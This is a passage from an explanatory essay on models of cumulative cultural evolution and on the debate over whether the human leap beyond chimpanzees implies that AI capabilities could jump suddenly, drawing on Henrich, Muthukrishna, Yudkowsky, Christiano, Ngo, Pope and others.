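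Researchers also disagree about what "complex" means. Applying the model to tools requires assuming that complex tools are harder to copy. Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, instead defined complexity by how much the parts of a thing depend on one another. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) used his definition in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* and found that population size mattered much less. Henrich and colleagues regard this as a question about how to measure the model's terms, not a fault in the model. That is a fair defense of the equation, but anyone using it to explain real tools still has to choose a measure of complexity, and that choice affects how much population size appears to matter.

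The laboratory experiments on group size broadly agree with these models. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that knowledge is also more likely to accumulate when people can use teaching or language. These findings support the claim that fidelity and group size matter. They are weaker evidence for a threshold, because steady improvement without one would produce the same pattern.

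### Brains that grow with knowledge

Henrich's model assumes that everyone has the same learning ability. Muthukrishna and colleagues instead let brains evolve along with knowledge. Their simulation begins with 50 groups of ten individuals, who have small brains, know nothing and learn only on their own. It runs for 200,000 generations, roughly the time since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

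Each simulated individual inherits its parent's brain size and learning habits, with occasional mutations. It then learns either from its parent or by itself. After that, it gets a second chance to learn, alone or from other adults in the group, which represents a longer childhood. One individual in ten moves to another group. Finally, each individual either dies or survives to reproduce. Knowledge improves the odds of survival, and in most versions of the simulation it also leads to more offspring. Groups whose members know more can grow larger.

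In the simulation, the risk that an individual with no knowledge dies before reproducing rises with the square of brain size, from 1 percent at size 10 to 25 percent at size 50 and certain death at size 100. Knowledge lowers this risk, but nobody can know more than their brain can hold. A larger brain is therefore an advantage only if its owner can fill it with useful knowledge. Individuals who learn alone acquire an amount that depends on their own brain size. Those who learn from others acquire, on average, a fixed share of what their teacher knows, which measures copying fidelity. If nobody added anything or chose a better teacher, ten successive copies would preserve only about 20 percent of the original knowledge at 85 percent fidelity, compared with about 90 percent at 99 percent fidelity.

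Under the right conditions, a feedback loop develops. Larger brains hold more knowledge, which allows larger groups. A larger group offers more to learn and more good teachers, so individuals benefit from learning from others, doing so for longer and choosing teachers carefully. Knowledge then accumulates, and the benefits of still larger brains come to outweigh their drawbacks. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a culture as cumulative only if an individual with an average brain had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the group's average knowledge alone.

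Copying fidelity was the most important condition. When the simulation began with individuals who already learned from others, cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity passed about 85 percent. When it began with individuals who learned alone, which the researchers consider more realistic, fidelity had to be close to 100 percent. Learning from others helps little when nobody knows much, so the first individuals to try it do badly. A species can therefore keep learning individually even if it would do much better once everyone learned from one another.

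Knowledge accumulated only when individuals were moderately good at learning alone. If ancestors learned very little alone, there was hardly anything to copy, and if they learned very efficiently alone, copying had little advantage. The environment also had to be one where knowledge improved survival enough to offset the demands of the brain. Finally, knowledgeable individuals could have only somewhat more offspring than others. When a few of them produced most of the next generation, groups evolved large brains for learning alone, lost the variation that social learning needed to spread, and often died out.

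Because of these conditions, the model combines the two explanations of human success. Better copying starts the runaway growth, but only in a species that already has capable individual learners, and the larger brains that follow also improve individual learning. Average brain size falls for a time during the shift to social learning, because copiers need smaller brains than individual learners do. It rises again once most of the population learns socially.

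We can be more confident in the general mechanism than in the exact conditions. Muthukrishna and colleagues deliberately made social learning hard to evolve, so their model may exaggerate how accurate copying has to be. They also fixed copying fidelity, although in real animals it would evolve too. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) examined how fidelity evolves and found that accurate copying evolves when individual learning is costly and infrequent. Its evolution was also more robust when skills were simple and problems easy. If those conditions are hard to meet, this could explain why many species learn socially but very few accumulate knowledge.

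The simulation reproduces some patterns among living species. Brain size and group size correlated at 0.72 among simulated species that relied mainly on social learning, and at 0.42 among those that relied mainly on individual learning. Estimates for real primates range from 0.48 to 0.61. This is encouraging, but other models can also produce runaway brain growth. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner* identifies competition through scheming and deception as the main rival explanation, since each gain in cunning would favour more cunning in everyone else. The two processes could also work together. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* points out that the skills individuals copy could be social strategies as easily as ways of making tools.

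### Why a threshold is hard to date

These models show that a modest, continuous improvement in learning can have a drastic effect in the long run. They can't show whether the improvement was mainly in individual or social learning, because individual thinking can have thresholds too, as in Cantlon and Piantadosi's model of memory.

An effect that is drastic in the long run can also be slow. In Henrich's model, progress is slowest just above the threshold. When *a* is 6 and *b* is 1, a group of 250 is just above the threshold and gains only about 0.1 points per generation, while a group of 1,000 gains about 1.5. Improvement might therefore go unnoticed for many generations after a population crosses the threshold.

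Nobody has measured *a* and *b* for the skills of early humans, and nobody knows how many people shared knowledge at the time. Even good estimates of *a* and *b* might leave the threshold uncertain, because it is so sensitive to them. If archaeologists could establish only that the ratio of *a* to *b* for some stone tool was between 4 and 8, the number of learners needed could be anywhere from 31 to 1,674. The date when cumulative culture began is also uncertain, because Paige and Perreault's figure of 600,000 years ago, based on stone tools, is only a minimum age.

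## The argument from chimpanzees to a sudden jump in AI

A small improvement in learning can have an enormous effect after enough generations, at least in mathematical models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, thinks human evolution reveals something similar about intelligence itself, and that AI could therefore improve very suddenly. He made the case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and defended it in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. It runs roughly as follows:

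1. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, so a fairly small number of genetic changes must account for the difference between them.
2. Humans became far more capable in many areas at once, including some, such as nuclear physics, that their ancestors had never encountered.
3. Natural selection had neither the time nor any reason to add these abilities one by one, so a small change to an ape's brain must have produced most of them together.
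4. Some possible minds are therefore built in such a way that a small change in design produces a large, broad gain in ability.
5. AI developers are also searching among possible minds, and they can plan ahead, as natural selection can't.
6. An AI system could therefore make a similar jump, with little warning from the systems before it.

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky said that in this part of the range of possible designs "you move a bump and get a lump of capability". His 2013 paper adds a second argument, about AI that improves itself. Animals couldn't speed up the natural selection that improved their brains by becoming smarter, but an AI that redesigned itself would get better at redesigning. If intelligence doesn't become much harder to improve as it rises, Yudkowsky expects this process to accelerate until the AI is far beyond human ability.

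### Did bigger brains bring rising returns?

Yudkowsky finds no sign in human evolution that intelligence became harder to improve. By his figures, about 3.2 million years passed between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the later interval should have been much longer. He acknowledges that these are arbitrary points in the fossil record and that nobody knows how much cleverer our ancestors became in each interval. He therefore relies more on brain size, which grew at a steady or increasing rate.

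Yudkowsky's argument from brain size starts with the fact that the human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work with 19 percent. Natural selection should favour a smaller brain if further thinking had little value, with the saved energy going to, say, the immune system, but a larger brain if further thinking had a lot of value. Households face a similar choice when light bulbs become more efficient. They can pay less for the same light, but people who had been sitting in the gloom may buy so much more light that their bills go up. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Since our ancestors' brains grew about threefold (Yudkowsky says fourfold), he concludes that improvements in how brains worked made extra brain tissue more valuable.

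This is good evidence that extra thinking benefited human ancestors, though Yudkowsky admits that we can infer very little from it about the size of the benefit. It also doesn't show whether the extra thinking went mainly into learning from others, as it did in Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulation. Cooking could also have provided the energy for larger brains without any improvement in how brains worked.

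Human brains reached their modern size long before farming, writing or industry. Yudkowsky considers whether difficult childbirth limited brain size, but notes that many people have larger heads than average and that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. He accepts that the benefits of even larger brains may have levelled off. If they did, the returns he describes came when human ancestors had little more than stone tools, and something else drove the gains that make humans look so different from chimpanzees.

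He also argues that diminishing returns would have allowed other species to catch up. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has taken over the world by having much better poison, whereas only one species builds cities. But humans had close competitors, including the Neanderthals, and replaced them only a few tens of thousands of years ago. A species with a narrow lead can end up as the only survivor, so the lack of close competitors today doesn't show how large humanity's lead was.

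### Few changes, many abilities

The claim that few genetic changes separate humans from chimpanzees rests on how slowly natural selection works. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene that gives a 3 percent advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000, and has only a 6 percent chance of spreading at all. Six million years is roughly 240,000 generations, which leaves room for fewer than 300 such changes one after another. Many unrelated changes can spread at the same time, so the total could be far higher. But a complicated new organ needs changes that build on each other, and there wasn't much time for those. Anatomy also supports the claim, since a human brain looks largely like an enlarged ape brain. Yudkowsky compares human intelligence to icing on a cake, a small addition to what chimpanzees already have.

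Perhaps the change was small but extremely unlikely, and humans are here to wonder about it only because they live on the one planet where it happened. Yudkowsky answers this with an argument based on work by the economist Robin Hanson. If many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and every lock takes far longer than five hours on average, a few will still succeed by luck. Those few will open their locks at fairly even intervals, even if some locks are much harder than others. Extremely unlikely steps in evolution should likewise be spread over the billions of years of life on Earth, so a few million years is too short an interval for one of them. This makes a freak event improbable, but it leaves room for ordinary luck, such as an ape population that happened to live in the right place.

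It is less clear that humans gained their abilities all at once. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the leap unfolded gradually and has accelerated in recent centuries, rather than coming soon after the human line separated from the chimpanzee line.

Yudkowsky partly accepts this. In the 2021 exchange he says that a brain selected for chipping hand-axes, making water pouches and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough to build a nuclear plant, with the help of later mental tools that needed no new brain. His examples of these tools include writing and science, which are products of culture. Thousands of generations of learning came between the change in the brain and the nuclear plant, so the plant is poor evidence of what a small change to a brain can do by itself.

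The cultural account can also explain why the gains were so broad. An ape that became much better at learning from others would improve in every area where the others had something to teach. It wouldn't need a new ability to reason about metals, diseases or the weather. However, apes raised among people don't acquire anything like a human's abilities, so some change in the individual was necessary. The comparison with chimpanzees supports the idea that a small change in design can eventually have huge effects, but it doesn't establish that the change made individuals much better thinkers, or that anyone would have seen a jump at the time.

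### Christiano's reply

Christiano agrees that humans became powerful abruptly by evolutionary standards, but thinks this is a poor guide to AI. In a 2018 essay, which Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he argues that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that were good at ordinary chimpanzee life, rather than at making technology, doing science or building up culture. There may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture but weren't selected because they brought little immediate benefit.

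Features that nobody is selecting for can change abruptly. A company that breeds tomatoes to survive shipping will probably get slightly tougher tomatoes every year, but their flavour may change a great deal in a single year because nobody is checking it. Christiano thinks culture was more like the flavour. An individual gains little from passing on knowledge, even if groups whose members do so eventually take over the world, and natural selection doesn't favour a trait for such distant benefits. Once circumstances changed and the relevant skills began to help individuals, selection could improve them quickly.

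AI developers want their systems to be useful at every stage. If a simple change would make an AI much better at science, they have a reason to find it early, while the rest of the system is still crude and the change helps less. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly. In 2021 he added that if an AI becomes able to improve itself explosively within a day, another AI should have been able to do it within a month years earlier.

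Yudkowsky replies that choosing a different target doesn't ensure that small changes in design have only small effects. Natural selection found a small change with a large effect, so such changes exist regardless of what it was selecting for, and developers who aim directly at usefulness could find one too. Engineers building a bridge aim at usefulness from the start and may extend it by the same length every week, but nobody can drive across until the last section is in place. Yudkowsky's own example is a nuclear reactor, where the chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones but keeps growing if it leads to 1.001.

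*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes the related argument that natural selection moves in small steps, so if it produced a sudden gain, there is probably a cliff in the landscape of possible designs. A search that optimizes directly for intelligence might be more likely to reach the cliff, because it moves in whichever direction increases ability fastest. A commenter on the essay defends Christiano, arguing that if selection for general intelligence began only recently, progress since then could have been continuous and merely fast by evolutionary standards, without any cliff.

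Yudkowsky seems right that Christiano's reply offers another explanation of the human case but doesn't show that AI will progress smoothly. But one case in which a small change had a large effect is weak evidence about how common such changes are, or whether developers will find one before AI has become enormously useful in other ways. Yudkowsky himself accepts that present methods may take a more gradual path than evolution did. Developers train AI models by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a model's weights to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky thinks this lets a model pick up many shallow patterns from huge amounts of data, and so become useful in many areas without the deeper kind of generality he attributes to humans.

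Christiano and Yudkowsky also differed in how much they were willing to predict. One test case in 2021 was Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code. Christiano expected its value to start small and grow steadily, perhaps doubling every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead within two. Christiano's view is therefore easier to test. Smooth progress in coding would support it but would be only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's, because he mainly expects abrupt change once AI reaches a kind of generality it did not have in 2021.

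### What developers might overlook

Ngo, an AI researcher, breaks Christiano's reply into two questions. The first is whether simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture, which he gives a 50 percent chance. The second is whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, which he gives a 30 percent chance. Christiano's reply holds only if both answers are yes. If the two were independent, the chance of that would be 15 percent, yet Ngo says he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He considers the arguments speculative and thinks they cover a small part of what matters.

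To answer the question about animals, he distinguishes three kinds of skills: general cognitive skills such as memory, social skills such as reading emotions, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He thinks chimpanzees are fairly good at general and social skills but very poor at cultural ones. The table shows his three possible explanations, with the chance he gives each of being the most important.

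| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's estimate | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills aren't very useful until general and social skills are nearly human | 40% | Usefulness could rise abruptly once other abilities are good enough |
| The skills would be useful, but natural selection doesn't favour them directly | 45% | Developers who select for usefulness could avoid the jump, as Christiano argues |
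| The skills are too complex to evolve until general and social skills are nearly human | 15% | Developers might be able to add important abilities quickly once others are in place |

Culture might become useful abruptly, because the calculations on copying fidelity show that slightly more accurate copying can preserve a skill for much longer. Larger groups could have a similar effect. The case for neglect by natural selection is that language needs both a speaker and a listener, so the first animal to have it gains nothing. Speakers may also lie, and listeners may not share useful information in return. But Ngo points out that other kinds of helpful behaviour have overcome these obstacles, often by starting among relatives. He still gives neglect the highest figure, because he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

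He gives the complexity explanation the least support, although human infants' talent for learning language looks sophisticated. His estimates are, as he says, rough guesses, and 55 percent in favour of a sudden gain is too close to 50 percent to settle much.

His doubts about developers are easier to check against history. Much of the AI field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Ngo also suspects that people who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could do for an ape. Developers can learn from the example of humans, but they don't understand human intelligence well and know little about how their own models work inside, so they could easily miss an important idea.

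Growing computing power could make such an oversight matter more. If a new idea mainly saves computation, cheaper computation makes up for its absence and progress stays smooth. But if the idea works better with more computation, a delay makes the eventual jump larger. Ngo thinks AI may have moved from the first situation to the second. Forecasters call this unused potential an *overhang*, because it can be released quickly once someone supplies the missing idea.

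Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that this misses the point of Christiano's reply. He wrote that fairly simple changes must have made apes better at culture, since humans evolved, but that the important question is whether anything selected for those changes. He compared natural selection to a student who studies physics for years and then quickly learns abstract algebra for a research problem. A graph of the student's skill at algebra would show a jump, but the jump would mostly reflect what the student had been studying, rather than something about algebra. Shah thought that even developers who searched as blindly as natural selection should see smoother progress if they kept choosing the most useful systems.

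Ngo responded with a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah thought the monkeys would improve much more gradually than human ancestors had, provided the breeders rewarded early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking they would improve about as abruptly as human ancestors had.

Shah's condition about early signs seems crucial. The breeders would have to recognise behaviour that leads to civilisation long before it was very useful, and AI developers face the same difficulty. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* points out that they have mostly optimised narrow substitutes for intelligence, such as skill at a game. These substitutes can miss culture in particular. If developers grade each model only on its own answers, a model gets no credit for leaving notes that would help another model, much as an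 ape gets little benefit from teaching. Christiano's reply is therefore more convincing for abilities that developers measure directly than for the ability to build up a shared store of knowledge. Still, Ngo suggests that usefulness might rise smoothly even if developers overlook something big, because people can fill gaps in an AI's abilities, whereas an animal has to manage everything itself.

### If culture made the difference

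Part of Yudkowsky's inference would still hold if the cultural intelligence hypothesis were correct. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* describes culture as a second evolutionary process that began when ideas and practices started to spread from brain to brain faster than they died out. A small change in learning could still have taken human ancestors past that threshold. But a better individual mind would no longer be the main cause of the large gains, which would come only as knowledge built up.

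This casts doubt on whether AI could repeat the jump. Yudkowsky describes the objection himself. If humans gained most of their power when they became able to accumulate knowledge, and that can happen only once, then a mind somewhat better than a human's won't gain as much over humans as humans gained over chimpanzees. Quintin Pope goes further and rejects the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

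Yudkowsky answers that humans may have only just crossed the threshold. People pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, while AI systems might copy whole skills from one to another. He is willing to believe that humans crossed an important threshold, but doubts that such a young species is already 99 percent of the way over it "rather than 10% or 0.03%". He also gives the counterargument that going from accumulating no knowledge to accumulating a little may matter far more than going from a little to a lot. The printing press is some evidence for his answer, because it improved the spread of knowledge long after people had speech and writing, and large gains followed. But these gains took centuries, and other changes contributed to them.

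This answer moves the source of the jump from the individual mind to the way minds share knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view that better minds matter more than additional ones. His main example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played against the rest of the world over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and several strong young players coordinated them. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky later added a footnote saying that Kasparov had apparently been reading his opponents' online discussions, which weakens the example considerably. The crowd also played far better than its best members could have alone.

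Yudkowsky makes the same point about science. The number of scientists has grown enormously, but in his judgment the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He thinks an extra decade helps science much more than extra people do. That effect is hard to measure, and it fits the cultural account at least as well as the raw-cognition account, because time should matter a great deal if discoveries build on one another. Henrich's model also predicts that each extra person helps less as a population grows.

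Yudkowsky argues that the crowd lost because its members could share their thoughts only by talking and voting. He notes that a team of AI systems could probably have copied its best player's skill to everyone else. The chess game therefore gives much less reason to doubt what more AI systems could achieve than what more people can achieve. If AI systems learned to share skills that well, a group of them could improve suddenly without any change to the models' weights.

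## What a cultural explanation predicts for AI

People who think that culture made humans powerful have drawn opposite conclusions about AI. Some think language models may already have most of what culture can give them, because they learn by predicting much of what humanity has written down. Others think the largest gains may still be to come, because AI systems could pass knowledge to one another faster and more accurately than people do.

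### Starting with a library

An ape with a gift for language gains little from it while no other ape can talk. Language models don't face this obstacle because developers train them on a large share of the text on the internet, so a model that gets slightly better at learning from people's writing immediately makes better predictions. The supply of text should also change fairly slowly until AI systems add a great deal to human knowledge. A model's abilities should therefore rise steadily as it learns to use a nearly fixed body of text. This is a more specific form of Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, in which learning from culture is the ability that evolution did little to select for but developers have rewarded from the start.

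The argument would fail if the ability to use the library arrived abruptly, as when a student understands a textbook only on the fourth reading. It also covers only knowledge that someone has written down. Much of a surgeon's or a mechanic's skill isn't in any text, and neither are most failed experiments. A new source of such knowledge could give AI systems another large gain, perhaps as farming did for people who already had language.

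Vinding argues that the human leap can't happen twice. In his view, it was a move from no symbolic language to a rich one, and from no cumulative technology to a great deal of it. People already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a cleverer mind could only make the predictions slightly better, and biologists can't discover natural selection a second time. An AI that was somewhat better than people at building up knowledge would, on this view, probably join the human economy as one more contributor rather than start a civilisation of its own. Vinding thinks that what economists know about growth also makes a sudden takeoff by a single AI system unlikely.

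He uses chess to suggest that the best humans may be closer to the limits of ability than people assume. The Elo system rates players by their results against one another. A beginner might have a rating of about 300, Magnus Carlsen's peak was 2,882, and perfect play is estimated at about 3,600. The gap between a beginner and Carlsen is therefore more than three times the gap between Carlsen and perfect play. Computers took about four decades to get from beating novices to beating Kasparov in 1997, even with a millionfold increase in computing power.

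Medicine and engineering, though, have no known ceiling like the one in chess, where even a perfect player can't do better than win or draw every game. Vinding also calls improvements after the first steps merely quantitative, but some, such as the printing press, brought large gains.

Vinding also expects people to understand advanced AI much better than chimpanzees understand people, because physics, economics and game theory apply to any mind. That seems right, but it offers limited comfort, because someone who understands chess very well still loses to a strong program.

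### Learning that evolution threw away

In April 2023, Pope argued against the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which AI abilities suddenly become much more general and existing safety methods stop working. He attributes the human jump to a change in how much learning survived from one generation to the next. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, and the next generation inherits mainly its genes. Once humans could pass on even a little of what they learned, knowledge could build up at the speed of learning instead of the speed of genetic change.

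Pope estimates that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Each person's brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while natural selection makes one. If only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns survives in its culture, that still leaves about 120,000 updates.

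This calculation counts one brain update as equal to one generation of natural selection. Pope thinks this assumption favors evolution, because a brain probably learns more from each update. But a generation of selection tests every individual in a population over a lifetime and can make thousands of gene variants slightly more or less common. A brain update covers half a second of learning and might record only where someone put down a stone. If one generation of selection were worth 1,000 brain updates, culture would be about 120 times faster than evolution, and if it were worth 120,000, culture would have no advantage. The figure of one ten-thousandth is also a guess, so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

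The archaeological record doesn't fit a constant advantage of this size either. At 100,000 times the speed of evolution, human culture would have advanced as far in the roughly 290,000 years before farming as evolution does in 29 billion years, about twice the age of the universe. Tools improved, but nowhere near that much. Early cultures may have kept a far smaller fraction of what people learned, or much of what they kept may have had little practical use. Pope's number doesn't show how abruptly human abilities rose, though he is surely right that culture can change faster than genes.

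Critics object that many animals pass on some of what they learn, for example when the young imitate their parents. If this gave such an enormous advantage, other species should have built civilisations too. Pope replies that these animals have reached the limit of what they can pass on. A young chimpanzee that learns from its mother does better than its genes alone would allow, but the next generation gets only the same benefit. Human culture has no such limit, so each generation can start with more knowledge than the last.

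That is a good answer, and it resembles Morgan and Feldman's view that only human culture is open-ended. But it implies that the crucial change was whatever removed the limit, and researchers don't agree on what that was. Our ancestors may already have had plenty of capacity to pass things on but lacked one practice that made it worth using. If so, a single discovery might have started the whole process. AI systems could be missing a similar practice, such as checking a note before saving it for others.

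### Does AI development waste learning too?

Pope argues that AI developers waste far less learning than evolution did. To imitate evolution, they would have to train millions of tiny models, delete them all and slightly adjust the design for the next batch. Instead, they put most of their computation into training one large model, after using a little to test its design. OpenAI, for example, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the computation.

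Developers train each new model from scratch, and a leading model typically takes several times as much computation to train as the one before. If the increase is tenfold each time, all the earlier models together took only about a ninth as much as the new one, so even perfect reuse of their training would save little. Pope therefore sees no overhang in AI training comparable to the one that culture released in humans.

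He concludes that forecasters shouldn't use human evolution as evidence about the speed of AI progress. If peculiar features of evolution were bound to produce the human jump, it would have happened whether or not intelligence generally tends to improve suddenly, so it would not be evidence for such a tendency.

The logic is sound, but it requires certainty about the cause. Suppose someone initially gives a general tendency a 50 percent chance and is 80 percent confident in Pope's explanation. Suppose also that a general tendency would have made the human jump certain, and that the jump had only a 10 percent chance of happening if both ideas are wrong. The jump should then raise the probability of a general tendency from 50 to about 55 percent. With 50 percent confidence in Pope's explanation, the figure rises to about 65 percent. On these assumptions, the human case provides some evidence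 for a general tendency, though it is weak.

Pope's comparison also leaves out the waste that occurs when a model loses what it learned from users. In 2023, a user could explain something new to GPT-4, but the model couldn't use that information in a new conversation. Its weights hadn't changed, so whatever it had worked out with that user was lost, much as an animal's learning disappears when it dies. Pope is mainly concerned with training, where developers do use computation efficiently. But a model that serves millions of people also encounters a huge number of new problems after training. A shared knowledge store could preserve some of the solutions, so Pope's explanation of the human jump suggests that such a store might lead to another jump in AI.

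Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen in two ways. AI systems could take over AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contribute more than humans do. They could also collect their own training data. A bioengineering system, for example, might run experiments, learn from the results and choose new experiments much faster than human scientists can. Pope expects either route to produce a smaller relative jump than culture did, because neither would suddenly introduce a learning process many times faster than any before it. He also expects the gains to be less general, since a system would need new data from each new field.

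Both routes resemble culture quite closely, because one generation's work becomes the next generation's starting point. They could also be very fast. If AI systems could do everything human researchers do, in many copies and at high speed, they might make a few years of progress in months. Pope and his critics therefore disagree less about whether AI could advance quickly than about whether the comparison with chimpanzees is a reason to expect it.

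### What AI systems could pass on

In his March 2025 interview with Henrich, Patel made the case for a future jump in AI capability, from systems that can do anything a person can do on a computer. People have to teach every child from the beginning, but a developer can copy an AI system along with everything it knows. Such systems might exchange their internal states directly instead of using words, and there could be billions of them, all in contact. If one system learned a subject to doctoral level, every copy could have the same knowledge.

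Patel also applied this idea to organisations. A company that works unusually well is hard to imitate, and it often declines as people leave. If its staff were AI systems, the owners could save the whole company at its best, make a thousand copies and give each one a different engineering problem. They could also try many ways of running the company and keep the ones that worked.

Like the individuals in Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulation, AI systems may need a certain level of individual ability before they produce much worth sharing. They might then improve quickly by learning from one another.

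Whether developers would have to add social learning to AI systems deliberately depends partly on where it comes from in people, which is unsettled. If human social learning is a separate evolved skill, AI systems may need special training or software to match it. If it grows out of good memory, attention and general reasoning, sufficiently capable models might acquire it without anyone aiming for it, and the change could come as more of a surprise.

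In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that every earlier leap in intelligence was social. Language let knowledge accumulate, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate people over long periods. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't have to understand the economy his accounts helped run. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with a larger number of AI agents, which can copy themselves, divide up a task and combine the results. They also see a social process inside single models, some of which solve hard problems by simulating a debate.

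If this is right, developers should work as hard on institutions for AI agents as on the agents themselves. A courtroom works because the judge, the lawyers and the jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. Evans and colleagues think that large groups of agents will need similar roles, including some that check the work of others.

Evans and colleagues share Vinding's premise that human power comes mostly from interaction between brains, but their forecast is nearly the opposite. They treat cumulative culture as one in a series of leaps, whereas Vinding treats it as a step that can't be repeated. Their essay relies on historical examples, but the history is more mixed than they suggest. They say that none of the earlier leaps was an upgrade to individual brains, but the human brain roughly tripled in size over a period when culture was also developing. They also say that the next explosion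 has in a real sense already begun, but they don't name a measurement that could prove them wrong.

### Deciding what to keep

Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that progress requires selecting good ideas and continually building on them, as well as passing on knowledge. He thinks Pope pays too much attention to how much information humans and language models can transmit, and too little to the other two requirements.

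Byrnes imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody gave them new data. They can recognise which ideas make sense, discard the rest and start each day from what they kept. When Byrnes wrote in January 2025, public AI models could often judge an idea well within a conversation, but this didn't change what they knew afterwards. Scientists remove refuted ideas from their textbooks, and students learn from the corrected version. Without this step, errors build up in a store of knowledge, much as some groups in Lewis and Laland's simulation accumulated many poor versions of their skills.

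Selection is easiest when there is a quick, reliable test. The rules of chess determine who has won, and software called a proof assistant can check every step of a mathematical proof. The students in Lille could improve their wheels without understanding them because the experimenters measured each wheel's speed. AI systems that share knowledge should therefore make their earliest large gains in areas such as mathematics and programming. Progress should be slower in law or military strategy, where a bad idea can go unnoticed for years.

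Byrnes and Pope disagree about how far good judgment can make up for a lack of new data. Pope treats data as the main limit on what AI systems could learn by themselves. Byrnes replies that judgment determines which data are worth collecting and how much anyone learns from them. Some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, and published papers contain much evidence that nobody has analysed properly. If Byrnes is right, AI systems with good judgment could make a lot of progress before they needed a laboratory.

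### Henrich's doubts

Henrich told Patel that AI had great potential to expand the collective brain, though he had no strong opinions about how this would happen. He worried that perfect copying would remove a source of new ideas, because many innovations began when someone made a mistake in copying something and the result was better. He also said that chance meetings matter, citing a study of mobile phone data from Silicon Valley which found that companies were more likely to cite each other's patents if their employees went to the same coffee shops.

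Patel answered that AI systems could in effect meet everyone at once, and that the mistakes language models make might be a form of creativity. Henrich agreed that there might be a way to use these mistakes, but he worried that a large population of very similar AI systems might lack the shocks that keep disturbing human societies. Wars, epidemics, bad weather and economic crises bring in new information and new problems. He added that a perfect copy of a successful company might also fail ten years later, when everything around it had changed.

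Henrich added that some of the most important innovations were social and unplanned. He argues that one branch of Christianity turned European families into small, monogamous households, which changed how whole societies worked. He isn't sure that an AI would have thought of that. Presumably few people at the time could have predicted the effects either, so the example is better evidence for the value of having many different societies try things than for a special human talent.

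Most of these problems look fixable. Henrich suggested that having many different versions of a company would reduce the danger of copying one too exactly. Developers can also add random variation to what AI systems produce, train models on different material or give agents different tools. Finding changes that help is harder, because, as Henrich notes, once something works well, doing it differently almost always makes it worse. A population of AI systems would therefore need a great many attempts and a reliable way to notice the rare improvement.

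### More agents or better copying?

Henrich's equation for human skills can give a rough idea of how much these factors matter. Applying it to AI agents is speculative, because it wasn't designed for AI and nobody has measured its terms for them. The table shows the change in average skill, in points, per round of copying, where *a* is the copying loss and *b* reflects the variation among attempts.

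| Number of agents | Some copying loss (*a* = 6, *b* = 1) | No copying loss (*a* = 0, *b* = 1) | No copying loss, half the variation (*a* = 0, *b* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.8 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| 1 million | 8.4 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| 1 billion | 15.3 | 21.3 | 10.7 |

If copying loses nothing, a population of any size improves, so the accumulation threshold disappears. For 1,000 agents, removing the loss raises the gain from 1.5 points to 7.5. Adding agents then raises the gain by a smaller factor than it does when copying is poor. Going from 1,000 agents to a million doesn't quite double the gain, and going to a billion doesn't triple it. With the copying loss in the table, a million agents gain more than five times as much as a thousand.

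Uniformity could cancel much of the benefit of a large population. A thousand agents gain slightly more per round than a million agents that vary half as much. Copies of one model with the same instructions and tools might vary even less, which supports Henrich's worry about populations that are too uniform.

The equation gives progress per generation, so it leaves out how long a generation lasts, which may be the biggest difference between people and AI systems. A human generation lasts at least 20 years. If AI agents tested and shared improvements once a day, they would complete more than 7,000 rounds in that time. Doubling the number of rounds doubles the total gain, whereas doubling the number of agents adds only about 0.7 points to each round when *b* is 1. But a round can't be shorter than the test that identifies the best attempt. An agent can test a small program in seconds, while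 a trial of a new crop takes a season and a trial of a drug can take years.

These figures may also exaggerate the gains, because agents might run out of useful improvements or rarely produce an attempt that is far better than the rest.

### Who would get ahead?

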